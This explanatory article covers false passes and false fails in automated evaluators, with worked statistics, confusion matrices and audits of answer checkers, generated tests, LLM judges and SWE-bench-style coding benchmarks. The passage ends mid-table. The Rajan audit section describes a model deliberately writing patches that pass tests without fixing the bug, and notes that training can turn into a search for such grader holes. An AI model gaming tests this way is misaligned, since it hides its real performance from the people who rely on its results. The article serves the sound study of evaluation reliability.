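# False passes and false fails in automated evaluation, and why their effects differ

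## A pass-or-fail verdict and its two errors

An automated evaluator is a procedure that gives a piece of work a verdict of pass or fail without a person reading it. Researchers also call it a verifier, judge, grader or checker. Programmers have checked their code this way for decades, and schools mark multiple-choice and numerical answers with similar tools. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made such evaluators more important because LLMs produce programs, proofs and reports faster than people can read them.

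An evaluator can accept incorrect work, which is a false pass, or reject correct work, which is a false fail. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, counts both errors equally, although their consequences are seldom equal. A false pass can let a faulty program into use or add credit for a wrong answer to someone's score. A false fail can cause good work to be discarded or lead its maker to spend time trying to fix it. Which error does more harm depends on how the verdict is used.

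### Three kinds of evaluator

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, groups evaluators by what they compare the work with.

A test suite runs the work and checks the output. Suppose somebody asks for a function that gives the number of days in a month. The suite might call it with April 2023, January 2024 and February 2024, and pass it if the results are 30, 31 and 29. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes all three tests but is wrong for February 1900, which had 28 days.

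An answer checker ignores the working and compares the final answer with a stored one. If a homework website stores "0.5" and compares answers character by character, it will reject a student's answer of "1/2", an example that Gupta and Joshi also use. Better checkers first convert both answers to a common form, but how well this works depends on how many forms the programmer thought of.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether a piece of work is good enough. A shop might use one to check whether its chatbot's replies agree with the written refund policy. If the policy allows 30 days and the chatbot says "about a month", either an LLM judge or a person could reasonably pass or fail the reply. Some judges use a rubric, a list of written criteria that the work either meets or does not. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026)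 studies such judges on investment-banking tasks. For each task, an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) produces spreadsheets and slides, and the judge gives a separate verdict on each of 67 to 128 criteria.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Work is either correct or wrong, and the evaluator either passes or fails it, so there are four possible outcomes. A table that counts them is called a confusion matrix. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) contains a real one. An LLM judge marked answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had given to questions about statutes, and human raters marked the same answers. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the published percentages give these counts:

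| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | a = 612 | b = 9 (false passes) |
| Judge fails it | c = 108 (false fails) | d = 271 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these four numbers.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Statute judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | share of wrong work that passes | b / (b + d) | 9/280 = 3.2% |
| False-fail rate | share of correct work that fails | c / (a + c) | 108/720 = 15.0% |
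| Base rate | share of all the work that is correct | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 720/1,000 = 72.0% |
| Accuracy | share of verdicts that are right | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 883/1,000 = 88.3% |
| Precision of a pass | share of passed work that is correct | a / (a + b) | 612/621 = 98.6% |
| J (Youden's index) | 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate | 1 − b/(b + d) − c/(a + c) | 0.82 |

The denominators are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes mistakes. The two error rates are calculated over answers grouped by whether they are actually correct, so the false-pass rate, for example, is the share of all wrong answers that passed. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct. An audit can determine one of these measures without determining the other. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, human annotators re-marked 225 answers that the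 LLM judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They found 22 wrong answers in the passed half and 9 correct ones in the failed half, so the precision of a pass in the sample is 203/225, or 90.2%.

In the sample, the judge passed 22 of 238 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 9.2%, and failed 9 of 212 correct ones, a false-fail rate of 4.2%. These rates apply to ordinary use only if the judge passes about half of the answers it grades. If it passed one answer in ten, and the sample were otherwise typical, the same audit would imply a false-pass rate of 1.1% and a false-fail rate of 28.5%, and the judge would look strict rather than lenient.

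Accuracy has a different weakness. It can be written as

accuracy = 1 − (base rate × false-fail rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false-pass rate),

so whichever kind of work is more common dominates the figure. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, the agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria. A "judge" that answered "met" every time, without opening a file, would therefore be 66.3% accurate.

That judge scores zero on J, because its false-pass rate is 100% and its false-fail rate is 0%. J is also the rate at which correct work passes minus the rate at which wrong work passes. An evaluator that ignores the work and passes 30% of everything at random therefore scores zero too, while a perfect evaluator scores 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that J can fall as low as −1, and that a negative value means the evaluator would do better with every verdict reversed. The same paper recommends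 J for testing LLM judges, partly because it does not depend on the base rate. However, J treats the two error rates as interchangeable.

### What "positive" means

Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives, terms borrowed from medical testing, where a positive result means the test detected the condition it checks for. Evaluators check for different things. Gupta and Joshi count a response that earns a reward as a positive, so their false positive is a false pass. *Beyond Case Law* uses the same convention.

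Other researchers treat a fail as the positive result, so their false positive is a false fail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CP-AGENT*, describe a system that solves programming-contest problems and writes extra tests to catch its own bugs. A positive is a program that the tests flag as buggy. The generated tests failed 19 of 66 correct programs, which the paper reports as a false-positive rate of 28.8%. Dücker and colleagues take an unmet criterion as the positive class because finding unmet criteria is the hard part of the job, so their false positive is a met criterion that the judge marks as unmet. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 LLM judges that monitor an educational AI product, uses the term for an alarm about an output that was fine.

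Both conventions are valid, but a reader who carries a conclusion about "false positives" from one of these papers to another may get it backwards. The meaning of "precision" also depends on the convention. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 67.8% for their generated tests, meaning that 40 of the 59 flagged programs were buggy. If a pass counted as the positive result, the precision in the same data would be 81.0%, because 47 of the 58 programs that passed were correct.

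The names false pass and false fail avoid the problem, since they state the verdict and say that it was mistaken. They translate as follows:

| Term | If "positive" means accepted | If "positive" means flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | false positive | false negative |
| False fail | false negative | false positive |
| Precision of a pass | precision | negative predictive value |
| 1 − false-fail rate | recall, or sensitivity | specificity |
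| 1 − false-pass rate | specificity | recall, or sensitivity |

J comes out the same under either convention, because it subtracts both error rates and the order makes no difference.

### STRICT and LENIENT

STRICT and LENIENT are two invented evaluators. STRICT passes 2% of wrong work (its false-pass rate) and fails 18% of correct work (its false-fail rate). LENIENT has a false-pass rate of 18% and a false-fail rate of 2%. J is 0.80 for both.

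Some real evaluators have similar error rates. The statute judge, with a false-pass rate of 3.2% and a false-fail rate of 15.0%, is close to STRICT. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak LLM judge of science answers that is fairly close to LENIENT, with a false-pass rate of 19.8% and a false-fail rate of 4.4%, measured against a panel of stronger models.

Give each of them 1,000 items to judge, first with half of the items correct and then with one in five correct.

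| Base rate | Evaluator | Correct, passed | False fails | False passes | Wrong, failed | Accuracy | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | STRICT | 410 | 90 | 10 | 490 | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| 50% | LENIENT | 490 | 10 | 90 | 410 | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| 20% | STRICT | 164 | 36 | 16 | 784 | 94.8% | 91.1% |
| 20% | LENIENT | 196 | 4 | 144 | 656 | 85.2% | 57.6% |

At a base rate of 50%, STRICT and LENIENT have the same accuracy and the same J, and each makes 100 mistakes. But someone who uses only the passed items gets about one bad item in 42 from STRICT and nearly one in six from LENIENT.

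The gap widens when correct work is scarce. LENIENT still passes 18% of the wrong items, but there are now 800 of those instead of 500, so its false passes rise from 90 to 144 while its correct passes fall from 490 to 196. More than four in ten of the items it passes are now wrong, even though its error rates have not changed. This matters in practice because the base rate of correct work is low when problems are hard for whoever is attempting them.

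The general formula, with r for the base rate, p for the false-pass rate and f for the false-fail rate, is

precision of a pass = r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)p].

The calculation is simpler with odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − f)/p. This factor is 0.82/0.02, or 41, for STRICT and 0.98/0.18, or about 5.4, for LENIENT. A pass from STRICT therefore raises even odds to 41 to 1, which is the 97.6% in the table, and raises odds of 1 to 4 to about 10 to 1.

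A fail divides the odds that an item is correct by (1 − p)/f, which is about 5.4 for STRICT and 41 for LENIENT. At a base rate of 50%, 90 of the 580 items that STRICT fails are correct (15.5%), compared with 10 of the 420 that LENIENT fails (2.4%). Neither evaluator is simply better, because a pass from STRICT is strong evidence and a fail is fairly weak evidence, while the reverse is true of LENIENT.

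The accuracies also differ when the share of correct items isn't 50%. STRICT scores higher at 20% because most of the items are wrong and STRICT is good at failing wrong items. At 80% the accuracies swap, with LENIENT at 94.8% and STRICT at 85.2%. A published accuracy therefore depends partly on the test sample.

When nearly all outputs are good, false fails become the main problem, even at a very low rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* warns that in a mature product, a false-alarm rate of 1% is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real failures and overwhelm the analysts who review them. If one output in 1,000 is bad, an evaluator that catches every bad output and wrongly fails 1% of the good ones will raise 100 justified alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 outputs, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

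### The truth is also a verdict

All of these rates assume that somebody knows which work is correct. In practice, researchers compare the evaluator with a reference verdict from experts or a much stronger check, which they treat as the truth. Wang and colleagues used a contest site's online judge. For the banking data, two working investment bankers independently marked each of 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and made corrections. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria and differed on nearly 200. An evaluator that is "90% accurate" against such a reference disagrees with it about as often as the two bankers disagreed with each other, and some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference.

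*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how that can happen. The study tests LLM judges on answers that a model has drawn from source documents. An automatic label records whether each answer adopted a particular false claim that the test had induced. Judges sometimes flagged answers that the label marked as clean. The study's guide for human reviewers gives three possible explanations: the judge raised a false alarm, it found a different and real error in the answer, or the label was wrong. Only the first is the judge's mistake.

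Errors in the reference distort small error rates the most. LENIENT has 10 false fails among 500 correct items, a rate of 2%. If the reference wrongly lists five of the 500 wrong items (1%) as correct, LENIENT will rightly fail about four of them, and each will count as a false fail. Its measured false-fail rate will then rise to 2.8%, although its behaviour is the same.

The reference also depends on what people meant to judge. If a student reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, a checker that looks only at the final answer passes the work, which is correct if only the answer matters. If the point was to judge the reasoning, the same verdict is a false pass, as Gupta and Joshi note. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies this more demanding standard to mathematical solutions, using a second LLM to look for right answers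 that rest on unsound steps. Some of the statute judge's false fails were answers that agreed with the facts but left details out, which human raters passed. Whether those verdicts count as errors depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer about the law should pass.

### Five uses of a verdict

People and programs put verdicts to five main uses, and the choice between STRICT and LENIENT has to be made again for each of them:

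- Reporting a score: a researcher publishes the share of a model's answers that passed.
- Steering an agent: an AI agent reads the verdict on its own work and either stops or tries again.
- Choosing among many attempts: a model answers the same question many times, and the evaluator decides which answer to keep.
- Training a model: a training program rewards whatever passes, so the model produces more of it.
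- Teaching a student: a learner sees the verdict and revises the work, or what he or she believes about the subject.

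## Where false passes and false fails come from

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether an automated evaluator leans toward false passes or false fails depends mainly on what it actually checks and who built it. Even so, answer checkers typically produce mostly false fails, test suites produce both kinds of error, and LLM judges more often produce false passes.

### Answer checkers

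An answer checker first extracts the final answer from a response, for instance by looking for a number after the words "the answer is". It then normalises the answer, converting it to a standard form by removing spaces, symbols and units. Finally, it compares the result with the stored answer, as text, a number or an algebraic expression.

In the earlier example, the stored answer is "0.5" and a student answers "1/2". A checker that extracts the last whole number will pick out 2 and fail the answer. If it extracts the whole fraction, normalisation may still leave it as a fraction, and the answer then passes only if the checker divides 1 by 2 instead of comparing characters. Most errors of answer checkers are false fails because a correct answer has to get through extraction, normalisation and comparison, while a wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the stored one at the end.

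In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often four widely used verifier configurations fail to accept correct answers. Xin took 4,990 correct answers, most of them from well-known collections of mathematics problems, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Because the rewritten answers were still correct, any failure to accept one was a false fail, and Xin needed no human markers.

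| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest cause of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation (50.3% of losses) |
| Text, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-verify library, reading mathematical typesetting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-verify library, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

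The last two rows are settings of the same library, but they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. Most of the losses did not involve difficult mathematics. For example, an expression could pass on its own but fail with a full stop after it. The text normaliser rejected 25.4% of conversions between fractions and decimals, and the plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%.

These percentages differ from false-fail rates in ordinary use, because models write some variants more often than others. If a model never ends its answers with a full stop, a checker's inability to handle full stops doesn't affect its score. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that was tested on real model outputs for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In another study they cite, checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in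 mathematics, and at least 99% of the mathematics answers that passed were correct. On general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. An answer checker therefore behaves much like STRICT in the subject it was designed for, and can be far stricter in other subjects.

Checkers do produce some false passes. The second configuration in the table accepts a number *a* if it lies within one part in 10,000 of the stored answer *g*:

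|*a* − *g*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*g*|.

If the stored answer is 500, the margin is 0.05, so 501 fails. If the stored answer is 10,000, the margin is 1, so 10,001 passes. Xin tried answers that were off by one. Of those it judged, this checker rejected all with a stored answer below 10,000 and accepted all with a stored answer of 10,000 or more. A margin that grows with the stored answer makes sense for a measured length but not for a count, such as the number of ways to seat eight guests.

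An error of this kind is systematic: it depends on a property of the task or the work and recurs whenever that property is present. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the work is correct. An average hides this difference. The checker accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but none of them had a 16% chance of passing.

The same checker also shows why crashes should be counted separately. It passed every equivalent answer on which it reached a verdict, and its whole shortfall came from the 12.7% of inputs on which it crashed or timed out. If the surrounding program records a crash as a fail, correct answers that cause a crash become false fails. Wrong answers that cause a crash are counted as correct rejections, which makes the checker seem better at catching errors than it is.

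Finally, the stored answer may be wrong or incomplete. A wrong stored answer causes both false fails and false passes, because the checker fails correct answers and passes answers that repeat the mistake. One research team that Gupta and Joshi cite collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were correct. These had been marked wrong because the stored answer was incomplete or the comparison missed an equivalence.

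### What tests leave out and what they add

A test suite gives a false pass when a fault affects only inputs the suite doesn't test, such as the year 1900 in the earlier leap-year example. It gives a false fail when a test requires something the task did not, such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message.

Missing inputs were a serious problem in early work on programming contests. When DeepMind built AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs, in 2022, its researchers found that 62% of the passing programs they examined were wrong. They generated many more tests by altering the existing inputs, and the figure fell to 4%. (Both figures are shares of the programs that passed, so they correspond to one minus the precision of a pass.)

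In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later added 430,215 correctness tests to the same problem collection. A language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and the team kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output. Interpreting failures still took judgement, because when a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, the test could be invalid, the solution could be wrong, or the problem could be unsuitable for automatic testing. To get reliable labels, the team kept only 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

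Changes to large existing programs are harder to test than contest solutions because they can go wrong in more ways. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the project's code and must write a patch, a set of code changes, to fix the bug. The project's developers wrote the tests to accompany their own fix.

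In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, attempt 49 of the tasks by writing patches that would pass these tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each patch and compared the behaviour of those that passed with the developers' fix. On 11 tasks, or 22.4%, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. In another collection, R2E-Gym, this happened on 2 to 4 of the 16 tasks checked. Typical patches handled the exact inputs in the tests and little else.

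Gupta and Joshi give a false-pass figure of 28.5% for the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it predates a correction. Rajan originally reported 28.6%, then found that on three of the tasks, the model had been asked for a wrong patch but the only patches that passed were the developers' fix or a trivial rewording of it. An audit can therefore overcount false passes unless someone checks that the accepted work is wrong.

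The corrected figure is the share of tasks on which a determined search found at least one hole, not the share of wrong patches that pass. Of the model's 127 patches, 18 passed and behaved differently. Some of those may be legitimate alternative fixes, since two good patches can differ on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the report describes, the rate fell from 22.4% of tasks to 8.2%.

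Holes in a grader also cause fewer false passes when nobody is looking for them. On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, a similar attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from normal runs of five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. That count is a lower bound, and the reviewers who confirmed it were language models, but the gap from the attack rate is large. The difference matters if a model trains on the verdicts, because training can itself become a search for holes.

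OpenAI audited the same benchmark for the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced software engineers examined every task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce a detail of the implementation. For one task the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at once.
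- In 18.8%, the tests check features that the task description omits. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also cover two other bugs that the developers fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% have miscellaneous defects.

The first group contains the clearest cases of tests that reject correct work. In the second group, the tests suit the developers' original change, but the description leaves part of it out, so a patch that does everything the description asks still fails. This is a false fail from the agent's point of view, but a better description would fix it without any change to the tests.

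The 59.4% also comes from tasks that a strong model often failed, where over-strict tests are likely to be more common. The audit found 82 defective tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Rajan and OpenAI made opposite complaints about the same benchmark because Rajan examined patches that passed, while OpenAI examined tasks that models failed. Both complaints can be true, and neither audit measures the error the other found.

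OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision classed 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while engineers in a separate review put the figure at 34.1%. These totals include tasks with over-strict tests, which reject correct patches, and tasks with low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete ones. They also include tasks whose descriptions omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour, which is a fault in the question rather than in the marking.

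The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. One likely reason is that a missing test, unlike an over-strict one, doesn't produce a failed attempt for somebody to investigate. Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily remove these gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its tasks for a second version, and Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

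### Tests that language models write

Adding tests can reduce false passes, and language models can write tests quickly, but the extra tests tend to cause false fails. Gupta and Joshi describe an example from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the extended ones, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches from the SWE-bench Verified audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the developers' own fix. Some tried to import code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding such a test to a suite would block every correct patch as well as the wrong one.

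Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both errors on a larger scale. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 tasks, asked 12 coding agents to write tests for each task, and ran the tests on all the patches. Four of the agents illustrate the range:

| Agent that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
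| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 |

The values of J are minimums because a test run without a clear outcome counts against the agent in both columns. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tests that caught the most wrong patches, but they accepted only about half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests let through more than twice as many wrong patches but accepted far more correct ones. No agent did well on both counts. Even the best agent reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2% of tasks.

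A single test can produce both a false pass and a false fail. One task concerned a setting in the Caddy web server that lists several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but a test written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so it accepted a wrong patch. The same test rejected a correct patch because it required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. The bug report mentions neither requirement. Lu and colleagues treat the official tests as correct, after removing tasks whose official tests looked weak or over-specific, but here the generated test seems about as defensible as the official ones.

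Generated tests can also be too permissive. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from written specifications. To measure coverage, they planted an average of 74 faults per application, each breaking a single requirement. On the correct program, 96.1% of the tests by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed, but together those valid tests caught only 55.5% of the faults. Catching the missed faults often required a combination of inputs that no test tried. For example, one command was supposed to accept several files, but a weaker agent's test supplied only one.

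If 96.1% of tests are valid, a suite of 600 would contain about 23 invalid ones. Any one of them would be enough to reject a correct program, because a program must pass every test to pass the suite. Egashira and colleagues used a correct program to identify and remove the invalid tests before counting the faults, but somebody developing new software has no such program. With the invalid tests left in, the suite would fail nearly every program. If a developer deleted each test that seemed unreasonable, the suite would still miss almost half of the faults.

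### LLM judges

Some LLM judges receive a reference answer or a rubric, while others have to work out the answer themselves. A judge doesn't have to repeat a calculation or run a program, so a fluent solution with one bad step can easily pass. Some judges also accept answers with almost no content.

On MATH-500, the rule-based checker had no false passes and 10.4% false fails, while an LLM judge cited by Gupta and Joshi had 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false fails. The judge was worse on both measures, especially on false passes. On medical rubrics, they cite a weak judge that also leaned toward false passes, but less strongly, with 10.3% false passes and 6.8% false fails.

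In Rajan's audit, an LLM judge had to decide whether a newly written test would block a particular wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the test on both the wrong patch and the developers' fix, which showed that 30 were mistaken. Fourteen of those 30 tests failed the developers' fix, and the other 16 passed both the fix and the wrong patch.

In robotics there is often no test to run, because success depends on what has happened in a room. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey programs that language models write for robots and warn that learned judges can pass failed attempts. In their example, a robot has to put a coffee pot on a stove. A judge that sees only a few camera images may be able to tell that the pot has left the table, but not whether it is standing securely on the burner.

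On FailBench, a test of such judges, the best of 13 systems reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work that passes and the share of wrong work that fails. It equals (1 + J)/2, so J was 0.54. This score does not show whether false passes or false fails were more common. Li and colleagues also report a fault similar to the incomplete descriptions in SWE-bench. In about a quarter of the failed attempts that one robotics team analysed, the success condition was missing from the robot's instructions or the check contradicted it.

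Some model-based evaluators are strict rather than lenient. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied reward models, language models trained to score answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-pass rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Its false-pass rate matches that of STRICT, but its false-fail rate is more than twice as high.

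The wrong answers in that measurement were artificially corrupted versions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so the 2.0% false-pass rate could be too low. The false-fail rate is harder to discount. Turning a score into a pass or a fail also requires a cutoff, and moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lenient reward model can therefore become strict without any change to the model itself.

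### Why the rates are not constants

The rates above depend on the work being judged as well as on the evaluator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without access to the correct answers. The study measured a problem's difficulty as the share of all the models' attempts that failed.

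Judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers from stronger models. In the figures Gupta and Joshi take from this study, the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them grew stronger, so the false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83%. A plausible explanation is that a weak model makes visible mistakes, such as a line that contradicts the one before, while a strong model's wrong answer is usually coherent and contains one subtle error.

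An invented example shows how a rise in the false-pass rate can go unnoticed. Suppose the judge passes all correct work. A weak model gets 30% of its answers right, and the judge has a false-pass rate of 32% on the rest. The precision of a pass is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32), or 57%. A strong model gets 70% right, but the false-pass rate is 83%, so the precision is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.83), or 74%. Passed answers are more reliable for the strong model, although the judge is much worse at catching its wrong answers. Keeping only the passed answers raises the share that are correct by 27 percentage points for the weak model and by only 4 for the strong one.

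False fails were more common on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the study rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem to check a solution, and if it makes a mistake, it will reject a solution that disagrees with its own. Zhou and colleagues found no comparable trend for wrong answers, which judges rejected about as unpredictably on easy problems as on hard ones.

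A single false-fail rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. If nine in ten correct answers come from the easiest quarter of problems and the rest from the hardest quarter, the rate is 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 49.0%, or 5.4%. If half come from each, it is 24.8%. A judge that looks safe on a test of mostly easy problems may reject many of the correct answers to the hardest problems, where correct answers are rarest.

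Test suites are fixed programs, but their error rates vary for the same reason. When Rajan repeated the search for wrong patches with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a hole rose from 22.4% to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. In both searches, the model was given the first lines of the developers' fix. Without those lines, the share was 32.0%. The tests were identical throughout. An answer checker's error rate also depends on how the answers are written. For example, its false-fail rate can rise when a model switches from decimals to fractions.

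To simplify the arithmetic, the worked example keeps the error rates of STRICT and LENIENT constant. A real evaluator could have a false-pass rate of 2% on one model's answers, like STRICT, and 18% on the answers of that model's successor, like LENIENT. Anyone who relies on a published rate therefore needs to know whose work the evaluator was judging and how hard the tasks were.

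## How each error changes a measured score

When a researcher reports the share of a model's answers that passed, a false pass raises the score and a false fail lowers it, so the two errors partly offset each other. With r for the true score (the base rate in the earlier formulas) and p and f for the false-pass and false-fail rates, the expected result is

reported score = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)p.

The first term is the correct work that passes, and the second is the wrong work that passes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct. STRICT passes 82% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so its measured score is 16.4% + 1.6%, or 18%. LENIENT's is 19.6% + 14.4%, or 34%. Someone who saw only these scores might think they came from very different models.

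### Where the errors cancel

Subtracting the true score from the reported one gives the bias:

reported score − true score = (1 − r)p − rf.

The bias is zero when the false passes and false fails are equally numerous, which happens at

r = p / (p + f).

Below this crossover, the measured score is too high because enough of the work is wrong that false passes outnumber false fails. Above it, the score is too low. The crossover is 10% for STRICT and 90% for LENIENT. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with 30% false passes and 10% false fails, whose crossover is 75%.

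| True score | STRICT reports | LENIENT reports | Judge in Lee and colleagues' example reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% | 34% | 42% |
| 50% | 42% | 58% | 60% |
| 75% | 62% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 82% | 98% | 90% |

STRICT scores weak models almost accurately but increasingly underestimates stronger ones, and a perfect model scores only 82%. The over-strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified impose a similar ceiling. LENIENT scores strong models accurately but gives 18% to a model that gets everything wrong. Like STRICT, the statute judge in *Beyond Case Law* produces a score that is too low. It passed only 62.1% of the answers, although 72.0% were correct.

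An evaluator can report the correct total even when some of its verdicts are wrong. If STRICT marks 1,000 answers of which 100 are correct, it wrongly fails 18 and wrongly passes 18, so it reports exactly 10% despite making 36 mistakes. This can mislead a developer who checks an evaluator by comparing its average score with the average score people give. LENIENT would pass that check on a model with a true score of 90%, but it would overstate the score of a model with a true score of 50% by eight points.

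Marking more answers does not remove the bias. Researchers often publish a score with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A larger sample narrows the interval, but the interval stays centred on the biased score. Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge marking 1,000 answers, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores. The usual interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few of the 21.

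### Comparing two models

Many readers care less about a score than about which of two models is better. If the evaluator has the same error rates on both models, the bias does not change their order. The reported score can also be written as p + J × r, so when one score is subtracted from the other, p drops out:

reported gap = J × true gap.

With STRICT, models with true scores of 60% and 55% get measured scores of 50% and 46%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance, but the better model still scores higher on average.

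This protection disappears when the error rates differ between models. Suppose an answer checker often fails correct answers written as fractions, and one model writes fractions while another writes decimals. The first model answers 60% of questions correctly, but the checker fails 18% of those correct answers. The second answers 55% correctly, and the checker fails only 2% of those. The false-pass rate is 2% for both. The first model scores 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.02, or 50.0%, and the second scores 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.02, or 54.8%. The worse model now leads by almost five points. Systematic errors are therefore more likely to distort a ranking than random ones, since they can fall mostly on one model.

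Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general condition for an old and a new version of an agent. In the notation used here,

reported gap = J(old) × true gap + d,

where d = r(new) × [f(old) − f(new)] + [1 − r(new)] × [p(new) − p(old)].

The part of the measured gap that comes from the change in error rates is d. The order reverses when d has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than J(old) times that gap. This happens most easily when the true gap is small, because even a small d can then be large enough.

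Li also shows that the order of the two versions can reverse even when the evaluator treats both identically on every task. Suppose a new version solves ten tasks that the old one failed and fails six that the old one solved, a net gain of four. If J is 0.2 on the ten gained tasks because they are hard to judge, they add only two passes on average. If the judge is perfect on the six lost tasks, they remove six passes, so the reported change is a loss of four on average.

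To test how much this matters in practice, Li collected patches that 35 versions of one coding agent had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. Three LLM judges read each patch and the bug report without running any code, and Li compared their verdicts with the official test results.

| Judge | Median false-pass rate | Range across agents | Median false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
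| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

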